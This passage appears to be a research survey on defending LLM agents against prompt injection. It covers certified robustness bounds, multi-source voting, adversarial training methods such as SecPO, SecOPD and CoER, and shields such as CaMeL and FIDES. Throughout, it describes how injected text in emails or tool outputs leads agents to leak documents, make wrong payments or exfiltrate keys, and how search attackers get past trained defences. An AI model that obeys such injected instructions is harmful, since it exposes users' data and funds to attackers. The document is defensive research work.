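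An agent can still do well if an attack changes a few unimportant actions. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certified the total reward instead of each action. Their agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to every observation. The attacker has a single budget *B* for the whole episode, can spend it at the moments that matter most, and can adapt to everything that has happened so far. If an outcome has a probability of at least *p* without an attack, then

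probability under attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. An agent that wins 95% of its games is certain to win at least 74% if *B* = *σ*, and at least 36% if *B* = 2*σ*. The proof shows that, in the worst case, an adaptive attacker can do no more damage than one that spends its whole budget on a single number in the first observation.

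The same theorem gives an upper limit if one replaces the minus sign with a plus. Kumar and colleagues used it for rewards, but it would also cover rule violations. If a smoothed agent completes 10,000 runs without a violation, one can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below 0.03% and that an attacker with *B* = *σ* could raise the rate to at most 0.75%.

In a one-round version of the video game Pong, and in a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, the smoothed agents' guaranteed reward was higher than the reward undefended agents received under a practical attack. The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, but they did cover lasting influence, a feature of injections that defeats the bound for a single false observation. The agents looked at several recent frames at once, so an altered frame kept influencing later decisions but counted only once against the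 attacker's budget. That budget is the obstacle to using this certificate for email, because there is no useful way to add normal noise to a word or to measure a paragraph in units of *σ*.

### Smoothing with deleted words

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words from a text at random. Its certificates use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Random deletion also protects against insertions, because the original and the altered text can both shrink to the same shorter text.

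Suppose an attacker inserts *r* tokens and the defence deletes each token independently with probability *d*. With probability *dʳ*, all the inserted tokens are deleted, and the classifier receives only text it could have received without the attack. The correct answer therefore keeps at least *dʳ* times its original probability. The guaranteed fraction can't be higher, because a single surviving inserted token might change the answer.

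If the classifier is almost always right without an attack, the correct answer keeps its majority as long as *dʳ*, the chance that all *r* inserted tokens are deleted, is above one half. Deleting 90% of the tokens protects against up to six inserted tokens. Protecting against a paragraph of 100 tokens means deleting 99.3%, which would leave about seven tokens of a 1,000-token inbox, too few for any assistant to answer the mail.

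Huang and colleagues improve on a fixed deletion rate by deleting more from longer texts, which can usually spare more words. They tested this on tasks such as spam detection, using 5,000 shortened copies of each text. Compared with earlier methods, the average number of certified edits rose by more than 50%, and the median number of texts that a certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude is roughly five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, allowing one more edit in a text of a few hundred tokens multiplies the number of possible texts by about a million.

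Certificates for language models are similarly small. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified detectors that randomly replace some of a request's tokens and then judge whether the request is harmful. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificate covered 2.02 substituted tokens on average. When the attacker could change only a region at the end of the request, the certificate for a detector based on Llama 3 8B covered 6.41 tokens.

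They also note that 20 added tokens can make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A good detector should then change its answer, so a certificate that covered every 20-token addition would be a defect. The email assistant has the same problem with much smaller edits. Deleting "not" from "the transfer is not approved" reverses its meaning, so the assistant should respond differently. An edit budget far too small to cover an injected paragraph can therefore still allow changes that the assistant should not ignore.

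SmoothLLM, an earlier defence against jailbreaks, makes random changes to the characters of a prompt. Its certificate assumes that enough such changes always disable the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that they disable it with a certain probability. This weaker assumption may suit attacks made of nonsensical strings, which often stop working when a few characters change, but a false notice in plain English remains readable with several spelling mistakes.

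All these text methods also certify a decision, such as whether an email is spam. An assistant's reply can take countless forms, so its replies to the altered copies would rarely match.

### Certificates for whole conversations

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation as an SA-MDP. The state is a numerical summary of the dialogue so far. At each turn, the attacker picks a message from a small set around a reference message, and the model replies. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the conversation stays safe for *k* turns under the worst permitted attack.

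If the model stays safe with probability at least *p* at every turn, whatever has happened before, it stays safe for *k* turns with probability at least *pᵏ*. For *p* = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20, and 0.08 after 50. Guaranteeing 99% safety over 50 turns would take a per-turn probability of about 0.9998.

Liu, Chong and colleagues try to slow this decline by assuming that safety persists. They measure how far each state is from the unsafe region. They then assume that, with probability at least *β*, the next state is safe and keeps at least a fixed share of that distance. Under this assumption, the conversation stays safe for *k* turns with probability at least *βᵏ*, which they call an improvement when *β* is greater than *p*.

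But *β* can't be greater than *p*. Persistence requires the next state to be safe and to meet a further condition, so its worst-case probability can't be higher than that of safety alone. Yet for LLaMA-2, a model from 2023, they report sample estimates of 0.79 for *β* and 0.78 for *p*. To estimate *β*, they draw 100 combinations of a state and a permitted message from each group of similar states and count how often safety persists. This measures how the model handles typical permitted messages, but the theorem needs the probability for the worst one.

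Even if safety persisted in all 100 samples, the certificate would be weak. One could be 95% confident only that *β* is above about 0.97, and 0.97 to the power of 50 is 0.22.

They also certify each group of similar states separately and combine the results with persistence. According to their formulas, the combination can't give a higher bound than the grouping alone. But for LLaMA-2 over five turns, they report 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for the grouping, so their figures are better read as estimates than as proved limits.

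GPT-4o had the highest certified figures, 0.55 after 5 turns and 0.32 after 10. In tests where the requests gradually became more harmful, it stayed safe throughout 78% of 5-turn conversations and 62% of 10-turn ones. These rates are above the certified figures, but they don't show that the certificate covers such attacks. The certificate covers up to five character edits per message, and Liu, Chong and colleagues state that it doesn't formally cover attacks that work through meaning.

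In this model, the attacker is also the user, whose messages start from a known reference, which a stranger's email lacks. One could use the same email without the injected passage as the reference, but five added characters are enough for one short word.

### Counting corrupted sources

A different kind of certificate covers attackers who control a limited number of sources but can write anything in them. An injected paragraph then counts the same toward that limit as a single false word. RobustRAG (2024) applies this to systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. It reads each passage separately and combines the answers, so a few hostile passages have a limited effect on the result.

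*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to actions with fixed fields, such as a payment with a payee, an account and an amount. A model extracts the values from each source separately, and ordinary software then compares them.

Suppose the email assistant has to send the contract to a customer. The customer database, the contract and the latest email each give an address, and the attacker controls the email. The assistant accepts an address if at most one source gives a different one. It therefore accepts the correct address, since only the email differs, and rejects the attacker's address, since the other two sources differ. Even ten pages of instructions in the email could change only one of the three addresses, because the model reads the other two sources without seeing the email.

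With only two sources, each address has one source against it. The assistant can't tell which is false, so it has to stop and ask. In general, if an attacker can corrupt up to *k* of *N* independent sources, the correct value is certain to win only if

N > 2k

If at most *k* of *N* sources are corrupted, at least *N* − *k* give the correct value, and a false value gets at most *k* votes. Tolerating two corrupted sources therefore takes five sources. Fewer are enough for a weaker guarantee. If the assistant acts only when all the sources agree, one honest source prevents a wrong action, but one hostile source can stop the assistant from acting.

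This kind of certificate fits the expected-cost limit κ well. If each of three sources is corrupt with probability 0.01, independently of the others, at least two are corrupt with probability 0.0003. A wrong address would then get through in at most 3 runs in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for an assistant that relies on one source. If two of the three copy their data from the same place, the risk returns to about 1 in 100, because corrupting that place produces two false votes.

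Pandey and colleagues therefore count the smallest number of parties an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all support for a fact. Copies and extra records from the same party don't increase this count. Counting hostile entries in an agent's memory requires the same care. *SMSR* (2026) certifies agents whose memory contains a limited number of these entries, but if the agent writes a note after every interaction, an attacker could add more by sending more messages.

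Independent sources are scarce. Pandey and colleagues checked 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, and found a single authority as the source for about three quarters of them and three or more authorities for only 15%. They also tried to confirm which code repository each of 450 software packages came from. Three sources seemed to confirm the origin of 16% of the packages, but two of the three always depended on GitHub, so no package had three independent sources. Even these counts may be too high, since some apparently separate authorities could share information.

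The method was tested on five real models, using payment tasks with five documents each. In 54 of 80 tasks, one document contained an injection. Claude Opus 4.8 never followed it, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller models followed it every time they read the corrupted document. When these four models read all the documents together and acted on their own conclusion, they made a wrong payment in 72% to 100% of the attacked tasks. With separate reading and voting, no model made a wrong payment, and the agents refused at most 4% of legitimate payments.

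The test found no failures in 54 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, and the injections weren't optimised against the models. The proof is stronger support than the test, but it holds only under certain conditions. Each source must be authenticated, so that an attacker can't pose as several parties. The model must extract the right value from the honest documents, and because the same model reads them all, an error that affects all of them would defeat the vote. The system must also fix the type of action, the transaction and the eligible sources before it reads anything untrusted, and a user who asks the assistant to answer whatever needs an answer hasn't specified any of these.

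### Facts with a single source

When a fact has only one source and the attacker may control it, *N* = 1 and *k* = 1, and every value is possible. Pandey and colleagues prove that no method can act without risking an error in this case, unless it can check the value against something the attacker can't change. In their payment system, only one document source gives the account number, so the system checks the account against the payee's name at the bank and a list of approved accounts. The safety of that field depends entirely on those two records, since the vote adds no protection.

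The forged approvals in the previous section are an example of this, which is why the assistant needed a record that only department heads can write to. Existing benchmarks are little help for testing such systems. AgentDojo provides only one source for each fact, so an agent that required confirmation from a second source would refuse every task.

The supplier's question about the invoice also comes only from the supplier's email. But answering it without attaching a document doesn't break the assistant's rule, even if the question is a trick. The assistant can rely on the email for the question, and needs independent confirmation only before sending a document outside the company.

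## Does training for stable behaviour under attack work for language models?

Developers can also train the model itself so that hostile text changes its behaviour as little as possible. This gives no certificate, but it doesn't require a small edit budget or a second source. Robust reinforcement learning has used the same idea since 2020. While training a policy π to earn reward, the designer adds a penalty proportional to

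largest D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) ) over all ŝ in B(s)

where D measures how far apart two action distributions are. Zhang and colleagues developed this penalty, and Liu and colleagues later used it with the KL divergence as D.

For a language model, let x be a clean input, such as a user's request and the contents of their inbox, and let x′ be the same input with an injection added. Researchers make their training examples by inserting injections into ordinary text, so they always have both versions. Several methods from 2026 train a model to respond to x′ as the original model responded to x.

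### The behaviour to aim for

In the SecPO study, Chen and colleagues begin with an imaginary perfect model, which they call the oracle. On injected input, it acts as if someone had removed the injection. On clean input, it acts like the undefended model π₀:

π_oracle(· | x′) = π_oracle(· | x)

π_oracle(· | x) = π₀(· | x)

The first equation is injection invariance. Together, the two give

π_oracle(· | x′) = π₀(· | x)

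Nobody has an oracle, but anyone with the undefended model can compute the right-hand side for every training example by running that model on the clean input.

This target is stricter than the penalty for robots. That penalty compares two responses of the same policy, so an agent that ignores its observations, like the coin-tossing agent in the three-state example, satisfies it perfectly. Only the reward keeps training from producing such an agent. The language model has to match a fixed response that already does the user's task, and a model that sent the same reply to every email would be far from matching it.

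If an assistant were exactly invariant to every text an attacker could write, its expected cost under any attack would equal the undefended model's expected cost without an attack. It would also keep the undefended model's mistakes. If the undefended model leaks a document in 2% of ordinary runs, the invariant assistant would too, and it would exceed a limit of κ = 0.01 even without an attacker. Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that their method, RAISED, preserves the original model's errors in this way.

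### From Meta-SecAlign to SecPO

Meta-SecAlign, an earlier training method, uses pairs of responses to an injected input. The good response y⁺ does the user's task, and the bad response y⁻ does the attacker's. Training then minimises a loss called DPO (direct preference optimisation):

−log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x′) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x′) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in SecPO. The loss falls as the trained model makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than π₀ does.

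Chen and colleagues object to the standard of comparison. On injected input, the undefended model often follows the injection, and DPO in effect penalises the trained model for moving away from it. SecPO keeps the loss but gives π₀ the clean input:

−log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Suppose, for example, that the undefended model is 100 times as likely to give the bad response as the good one on the injected input, but a million times as likely to give the good one on the clean input. Partway through training, the two responses have become equally likely on the injected input. DPO measures progress from the undefended model's ratio on the injected input. The model has already improved on that ratio a hundredfold, so DPO gives the example a weight of 0.39 in the next update. SecPO uses the ratio on the clean input instead, and the model is still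 far behind it, so the example gets a weight of 0.80.

On any single example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the model in the same direction, but SecPO pushes harder on examples where the injection most changed the undefended model's preference. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO reduced the log-probability of the bad responses to about −400 and SecPO to about −700. At either value, the model practically never writes that exact response, so attack success rates are a better way to compare the two losses.

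### Feedback on every token

A model under attack often does both the user's task and the injected one. For example, it might explain biodiversity, as the user asked, and then add a sentence about winter because the text it was given contained a request for one. Only part of such a response is a good training example, so *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) scores each token separately.

The model in training (the student) writes a response z to the injected input. The undefended model (the teacher) reads the clean input and rates the same tokens. Each token's score is

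log π₀(zₜ | x, z₁ … zₜ₋₁) − log π(zₜ | x′, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

The teacher's input does not include the request about winter, so the teacher assigns a low probability to the sentence answering it, and that sentence's tokens get low scores. The explanation of biodiversity still scores well. The sum of these scores, averaged over the student's responses, is the negative KL divergence between student and teacher. This makes SecOPD the closest of these methods to KL regularisation.

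Peng and colleagues tested this training on Qwen3.6-27B with SEP, a benchmark of text tasks that each contain an unrelated injected request. For each defence, they trained a new PISmith attacker and gave it ten attempts per example. The attack success rate was 97.9% for the undefended model, 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward per response, and 9.0% for SecOPD.

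The 94.0% and 9.0% figures come from tests of written answers, not agents. On AgentDojo's fixed injections, SecOPD did only slightly better than Meta-SecAlign (4.7% compared with 5.5%). Reinforcement learning did best, at 0.7%, but it reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 92.8% to 82.5%, while SecOPD reduced it to 90.7%. *PIPETTE* found a larger drop with SecOPD in a separate test, from 93.8% to 84.5%.

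Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that the undefended model solved and the SecOPD model did not. Only four failures came from wrong reasoning, while in 20 the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. SecOPD also trains the model to reason as if there were no injection, so its written reasoning contains no mention of one. A monitor that checks this reasoning for signs of an attack would lose a useful clue.

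### Keeping useful guidance

A model can resist injections by refusing to act on anything a tool returns, as the defended agent did when it stopped at the verification code. Dhouib and colleagues designed RAISED to make this shortcut fail in training. The undefended model first generates small tasks with working tools and solves them. Many of these tasks require the model to act on something in a tool's output, such as a required next step or a way to recover from an error. The same model then writes injections for these outputs without seeing the user's request.

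The student next learns to predict the teacher's tokens in each solved task. It sees the tool outputs sometimes with the injection and sometimes without, but the target is always the teacher's distribution on the clean version:

loss = sum over tokens of KL( π₀(· | clean history) ‖ π(· | clean or injected history) )

The useful guidance appears in both versions, so a student that ignored it would predict the next step badly.

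The benefit is clearest on AgentDyn, where tool outputs can contain legitimate instructions. An undefended Gemma model completed 61.7% of ordinary tasks, and the RAISED version completed 60.0%. A version that Dhouib and colleagues trained with SecAlign++, Meta-SecAlign's method, completed 45.6%. Both defences cut the attack success rate from 53.4% to below 2%. The attacks were fixed, however, and RAISED's threat model doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

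### Training against an attacker that searches

Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD insert mostly simple injections during training. Robust reinforcement learning offers a reason to use stronger ones. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues introduced ATLA, which alternates between training an adversary against a fixed agent and training the agent against the fixed adversary. They compared it with an older form of adversarial training that used a weaker attack. On the one-legged robot Hopper, an agent trained with the older method earned a reward of 291 under the strongest attack tried, less than the 636 earned by an agent without any defence. ATLA with memory raised the reward to 1,224, and adding the smoothness penalty raised it to 1,772.

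Chen and colleagues used a similar loop in SecPO. For each training example, one language model proposes eight versions of the injection, the model in training responds to them, and another model judges how far each response follows the attacker. The best version starts the next round. After 30 rounds and 240 attempts, SecPO trains on the strongest injection found. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for an 8-billion-parameter model. They then reused the stored injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, so the larger model never faced attacks adapted to it during training.

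The search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* was run on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts per case. It succeeded in 65 cases (81.3%) against the undefended model, 63 (78.8%) against Meta-SecAlign and 7 (8.8%) against SecPO. With so few cases, the true rate for SecPO could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The SecPO model completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model.

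The training examples contained no tool use, so the resistance carried over from written answers to agents. It also extended to injections close to the user's task, such as a request for a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the user wants a diagnosis. On 481 cases of this kind from another benchmark, attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% of the time against SecPO.

#### Stronger attackers can give worse training data

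*PIPETTE* describes an experiment in which the attacker that succeeded more often usually produced worse training examples. On 560 tasks with a small Qwen model, PISmith found a working injection for 68.75%, and RL-Hammer for 33.39%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one defender on each collection of injections, and attacked both defenders with three new methods. The highest attack success rate was 47.5% against the defender trained on PISmith's injections and 27.5% against the defender trained on RL-Hammer's. RL-Hammer's collection also produced the safer model in two of the three remaining comparisons.

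The likely cause is repetition. An attacker rewarded only for success can find one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, and reword it thousands of times. PIPETTE's attacker is therefore also rewarded for variety. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. The attacker earns more for injections that the known strategies explain poorly. In all four comparisons, the defender trained on PIPETTE's collection of injections was the safest, although the collections also differed in size.

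PIPETTE's defence combines a reward for safe completion with a score for each token. The score compares how likely the token is when the model is told to ignore the injection and when it is told to follow it. On 40 AgentDojo cases with up to 248 attempts each, the attack success rate on Qwen3.6-27B was 70% without a defence, 30% with SecOPD and 5% with PIPETTE. The attacker used a model with only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might have found more successful attacks.

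#### Training both sides together

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a game between an attacker and an agent, in which the attacker can act several times during one run. The attacker sees the agent's tool calls and can revise its next injection in response, which makes it more like the adversary in an SA-MDP than someone who sends a single email. Both sides learn at the same time, and they also play against earlier versions of each other so that the agent doesn't forget how to resist old attacks.

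This joint training reduced the ASR on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 41.3% to 25.8%. In a final stage, the trained attackers attacked two stronger models, and the agent learned from the runs in which those models finished the task safely. The ASR fell to 0.2%, and the share of attacked runs that the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% at the start to 76.2%.

The final stage needed both the trained attackers and the jointly trained agent to bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. When the original model learned from the same number of demonstrations recorded under fixed attacks, the ASR was 15.0%. Changing only the demonstrations to ones recorded under the trained attackers lowered it to 6.0%, and changing only the starting model to the jointly trained agent lowered it to 9.0%.

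The agent's reward in this game is 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely and −1 for any successful attack. These rewards permit much more risk than a limit like κ = 0.01. If the agent can either stop or continue, and continuing finishes the task unless an attack succeeds with probability *p*, then continuing earns 1 − 2*p* on average. This is better than the −0.2 for stopping whenever *p* is below 0.6. To make the agent stop at a risk of 1%, the penalty for a successful attack would have to be 119 instead of 1. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty during training, so it doesn't have to be guessed. CoER's low ASR shows that the agent learned to ignore injections, so it seldom faced this choice, but nothing in its training enforces a limit.

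OpenAI has used the approach on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company used an attacker trained by self-play to make GPT-5.6 more resistant. Robustness improved as the researchers increased the attacker's search, the training compute and the number of training environments together. The attacker had less practice with multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol still produced incorrect results fairly often in the near-target tests.

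The table gives one main result for each method. The attackers and models differ, so the rows do not rank the methods.

| Method and model | Attack | ASR before / after training | Ordinary tasks completed before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecOPD, Qwen3.6-27B | PISmith on SEP, 10 attempts | 97.9% / 9.0% | 92.8% / 90.7% (AgentDojo) |
| RAISED, Gemma-4-12B | Fixed, AgentDojo | 39.5% / 1.0% | 84.5% / 83.5% |
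| SecPO, Qwen3.6-27B | Search on AgentDojo, 800 attempts | 81.3% / 8.8% | 89.7% / 90.7% |
| PIPETTE, Qwen3.6-27B | Search on AgentDojo, 248 attempts | 70.0% / 5.0% | 93.8% / 92.8% |
| CoER, Qwen3.5-9B | Trained attacker, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 41.3% / 0.2% | 77.9% / 80.5% |

### Does the warning about KL regularisation apply?

KL regularisation did not reliably keep Liu and colleagues' robots within their cost limit. If the same weakness affects language models, training a model to behave under attack as it does on clean inputs will probably fail against some attacks that were not used in training.

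In a later test of SecOPD, Chen and colleagues confirmed its attack success rate of 9.0% under PISmith, but a search attack with 800 attempts per example succeeded 86.7% of the time. When they retrained SecOPD with the stronger injections from SecPO and changed nothing else, the rates fell to 0.4% under PISmith and 34.4% under the search attack. So the same training objective can do badly or fairly well, depending on the attacks in the training data. Some of the gap between the two attackers' success rates must come from the number of attempts.

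The training objective also matters. When Qwen3.6-27B was trained on the stored strong injections with Meta-SecAlign's DPO loss, the search attack succeeded on 60.9% of SEP examples. Training on the same injections with the SecPO loss lowered this to 13.3%. Strong attacks were not enough without a suitable loss, just as ATLA worked best on robots when combined with the smoothness penalty.

What the model is trained to match also matters. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two targets. One version trained the model to reproduce the original model's clean response word for word, including its reasoning. The other trained the model's internal activations, rather than its response, to match their clean values at the last few tokens before the response begins. These tokens, typically about six,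 are the same in the clean and attacked inputs.

On GPT-OSS-20B, matching the response worked better than matching activations against fixed attacks. On one benchmark, the attack success rate was 4.4% for matching the response and 29.6% for matching activations. Against an attacker trained on the defended model, matching the response did worse, with a rate of 57.4% compared with 37.0% for matching activations. Neither version was robust on a small Gemma model. Shah and colleagues studied single written answers, so the ranking might differ for agents.

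The robots failed partly because a false observation may also be a true state that calls for a different action, so regularisation can teach the agent the wrong response to that state. This is less of a problem for language models, because ignoring most training injections, such as a stranger's request to add a sentence about winter, rarely harms the user's task. It is still a problem for claims that are sometimes true. If the training data included false reports that a department head had approved a transfer, the model would learn to disregard genuine reports too. SecAlign-70B's poor results on emails with false authorisations show that resistance to obvious commands need not extend to such claims.

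### Random disturbances

Language model agents also face disturbances that are not attacks. Companies often shrink a model before deploying it, by removing parts of the network or storing its numbers less precisely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* that agents trained with reinforcement learning perform badly after such changes. Removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer nearly eliminated an agent's success on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They propose adding random noise to the agent's internal layers during training, with less noise where the agent is more sensitive.

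This method changes the policy instead of its observations, and its goal is a weaker kind of robustness. An agent counts as robust if, with probability at least 1 − β, its reward under a random disturbance is no more than ε below its average under such disturbances. With β = 0.01, an agent can fail completely under one disturbance in a hundred and still meet this definition. That can be acceptable when disturbances are random, but an attacker would search for one that makes the agent fail, and would target the sensitive places where this training uses the least noise.

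Wang and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which every disturbance must be harmless, but consider it too restrictive in practice. A limit that must hold even under the worst injection is a requirement of this kind. Training with random noise did not protect Liu and colleagues' car against every disturbance either.

### The attacker that training never meets

Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds only for an agent tested against the true maximum-cost attack, and no one knows how to find that attack among all the texts an attacker could write. SecPO, PIPETTE and CoER instead train on the strongest attacks that a search finds.

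Results from CoER suggest that the choice of attacker can matter a lot. Its final training stage cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 0.2% against the researchers' own attacker, but only from 15.8% to 14.1% on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks. The tasks also differed, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues warn that their attacker and defender come from the same base model, and that a different kind of attacker could expose weaknesses their training missed.

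SecPO gives more encouraging evidence. Its training used one search method, and the tests used two others and PISmith. On SEP, none of these three attacks succeeded in more than 13.3% of cases against Qwen3.6-27B. The model's resistance therefore extended beyond the method used in training, though all of these attacks use language models to write readable text and may miss the same weaknesses.

A small average difference from clean behaviour can't replace the missing worst-case guarantee. On 500 ordinary questions, RAISED kept the average KL divergence from the original model to 0.001 per token, about a thirtieth of the figure for DPO. If it did equally well on injected text, the divergence would add up to 0.1 over a 100-token reply. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the divergence, here 0.22, so the probability of a leak could still rise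 by up to 22 percentage points. Guaranteeing a rise of at most one point would require a divergence 500 times smaller for every injection, not just on average.

Whether such a model is safe enough for the email assistant depends on how many times the attacker can try. None of AgentDojo's 949 fixed injections succeeded against the SecPO model. If those cases were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.3%, well within a limit of one leak in a hundred runs. But with 800 attempts per case, the success rate was 8.8%. An attacker with access to a copy of the assistant can make these attempts in private and send the user only the version that worked.

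## Can rules hold when the model itself is deceived?

An attacker who can try 800 times will sometimes deceive even a well-trained model. The developer can still prevent the harm with a shield, which is ordinary software that checks each action the model proposes and blocks any that would break a stated rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as a component that may misbehave and needs outside limits, just as an operating system treats the programs it runs.

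### A guarantee for any text

Let *z* be the part of the true state that neither an attacker nor the model can change. For the email assistant, it would contain the record of approvals and the list of company addresses. Suppose the cost of an action *a* depends only on *z* and *a*. The shield executes the action if c(z, a) = 0, and otherwise substitutes one that has no cost, such as asking the user. Then for every text *p* that an attacker could write,

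Cost(π under p) = E[ c(z₀, a₀) + γ c(z₁, a₁) + γ² c(z₂, a₂) + … ] = 0

because every action *aₜ* that the shield executes has a cost of 0. The text can still influence which allowed action the model chooses, and so how much reward it earns. The proof assumes nothing about the model and sets no limit on the length of *p*, whereas certificates with an attack budget cover only a few changed words.

The guarantee has four conditions:

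- The designer has written the rule correctly. If the rule covers only attachments, the assistant can paste the contract into the body of an email.
- The shield's inputs are trustworthy. If the assistant can write to the record of approvals, an injection can make it enter a false approval first.
- Every effect passes through the shield. If the assistant can also run code that opens its own network connection, checking the mail tool is not enough.
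- A safe action always exists. The assistant can always ask the user, but a car close to a cliff may have no safe action left.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a failure of the first condition. Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had mistakenly listed one such command as harmless. An injection could make Claude Code use that command to send out secret keys.

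*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a direct test of the guarantee. The researchers altered their agent so that whenever part of it read an injection from AgentDojo, it received the attacker's text as its only instruction. With Claude Opus 4.7 and the policy switched on, none of 735 attacks succeeded, compared with 310 without the policy. The policy also reduced how often the agent completed the user's task, from 523 runs to 351.

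### Shields in reinforcement learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from research on verifying computer systems. The designer states a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm treats the task as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. It finds the states from which the agent can always avoid a violation, and the shield blocks any action that could take the agent out of them. The shield would therefore slow a car long before it reached the cliff.

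The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by correcting an unsafe choice. Either way, the agent can follow any policy within the safe actions. The simplified model doesn't need exact probabilities, but it has to include everything the real environment might do. For example, putting the contract in a shared folder may break no rule at the time, but the shield has to block the upload if someone else could later open that folder to outsiders.

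### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a system from 2025, limits what a deceived model can do by fixing the agent's program before the agent reads anything untrusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and a separate, quarantined model reads. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to answer the supplier's question about the invoice:

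1. The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest message, extracts the invoice number, looks it up, drafts a reply and sends it to the supplier.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the supplier's message, including the hidden passage, in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns an invoice number. The hidden passage may cause it to return something else, but this model has no tools and the program contains no step that forwards the contract.
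4. The interpreter keeps track of which data the draft depends on. Before sending it, the interpreter checks that the supplier is allowed to read all of that data.

If the attacker turned the invoice lookup into a lookup of the contract, the draft would inherit the contract's restrictions, and the check in the last step would stop the draft. The program can also contain branches, such as one for invoices and one for meetings. Untrusted text can influence which branch the interpreter takes, but it cannot add a new one.

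*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

### Tracking where data came from

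The check in CaMeL's last step is a form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and passes them on to everything computed from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label shows whether data is trusted, and text that draws on any untrusted source is labeled untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

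FIDES can then enforce two policies. One permits actions with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced them. The other lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy limits what an attacker can obtain, but it doesn't stop an injection from influencing the agent.

An agent that had to treat everything as untrusted after opening one email could do very little. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, but can reveal small pieces of information about it. For the colleague's request to move a meeting, a quarantined model reads the message and answers only yes or no to whether it contains such a request. The planning model sees this answer and decides whether to change the calendar. An attacker can influence the answer, but a single yes or no can't carry an instruction. The new time goes to the calendar tool in a variable,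 so the planning model never reads it.

Costa and colleagues tested the policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 injections. With checks, neither that agent nor FIDES carried out any, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark counted as successes but that broke no policy. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent must see some data before choosing its actions.

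| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Actions depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

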